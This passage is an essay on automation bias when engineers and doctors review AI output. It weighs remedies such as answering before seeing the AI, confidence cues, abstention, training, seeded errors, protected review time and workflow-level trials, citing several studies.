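The remedy closest to Siddique's engineer-first order is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public identified an object, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning abandoning one's own answer for incorrect advice, was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These effects are much smaller than those among the radiologists, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to recording an answer first. The researchers also note that their design covers only cases where people followed wrong advice, not cases where they missed a problem because the AI didn't flag it.

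Doing a full analysis before every AI consultation takes a lot of work. The engineer could instead answer only the questions the decision depends on, such as the load on a hole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence on this approach. People who saw the model's leading answers scored 17.4 points higher than unaided people when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did not score significantly higher, and they adopted its wrong answer more often than not. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern, but when the model was right, they scored 25 points lower than people who had seen its answers.

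*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff. People who saw an AI's full output relied on it too much. Those who saw only its search results did no better or worse than people without help, perhaps because they ignored the results.

A second opinion can help people decide when to doubt an AI's recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also learned how accurate the model was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible. Such a light may help engineers catch a wrong number more than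 a missing hazard, since none of the systems in Litvak's test found the seven omissions.

Designers can also withhold answers when the model is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this lessened the harm to clinicians' accuracy overall but led them to miss more real conditions. An inspection program should therefore report when it has abstained, like a concession tool that finds no comparable case, and the inspector should then examine the part without help.

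Training is the most common remedy, but the doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and many still followed wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI after such training. Training may therefore help people make better use of good advice without making them much better at rejecting bad advice.

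Planted (or seeded) errors could make training more realistic. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. An engineer who finds several serious mistakes in her first week with a tool may stay more alert. The inference is reasonable, but someone would need to test whether the effect lasts for months.

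Seeded errors are better established as a way to measure reviewers. They should include omissions as well as wrong values, and someone must list them and remove every one before the document is used. A company also needs a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so combining a whole team's results makes more sense than grading individuals.

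Protected review time has less direct evidence behind it, although the table above suggests how much it could matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many approval forms create this problem. If an engineer can accept "use as is" with one click but has to write a page to reject it, a busy engineer has a reason to accept. Requiring the same written reasons for both answers would remove the difference. A company could also set the hours for review before it introduces the tool, and change them only on evidence about missed problems rather than on how quickly the tool produces a draft.

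### Assessing the whole workflow

A tool's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people will perform with it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in which doctors had conventional resources, with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that tested only the model would have expected a large improvement. The doctors must have set aside much of its good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

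Siddique therefore wants companies and assessors to qualify the workflow as well as the tool. Two hazard tables can look identical even if an engineer reasoned through every line of one and only edited the other. He suggests that assessors ask which order of work the company used for each part of the analysis, whether there is evidence that the AI is good enough for that order, and how many findings came from the AI. A company can answer the first and last questions only if it records when each engineer saw the AI's output and what the engineer had written by then.

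Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing language models on unpublished or newly built cases with expert reference analyses, and measuring both review effort and hazard coverage. Researchers could use the same cases to test complete workflows. They would randomly assign engineers to the different orders of work or to a group without AI, and give every group the same number of hours. They would then count real hazards found, false entries and wrongly dismissed suggestions.

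Such a trial could be small and still test Siddique's main claim. Suppose a system has 20 known hazards and the AI's draft contains 13 of them, or 65%. Ten engineers review the draft separately, and each could find the 7 hazards that the AI missed, for a total of 70 possible finds. With Siddique's values, they would make about 6 of those finds. If the draft did not affect them and they had all the time they needed, they would make about 60, or somewhat fewer if the hazards that the AI missed are also hard for people to find.
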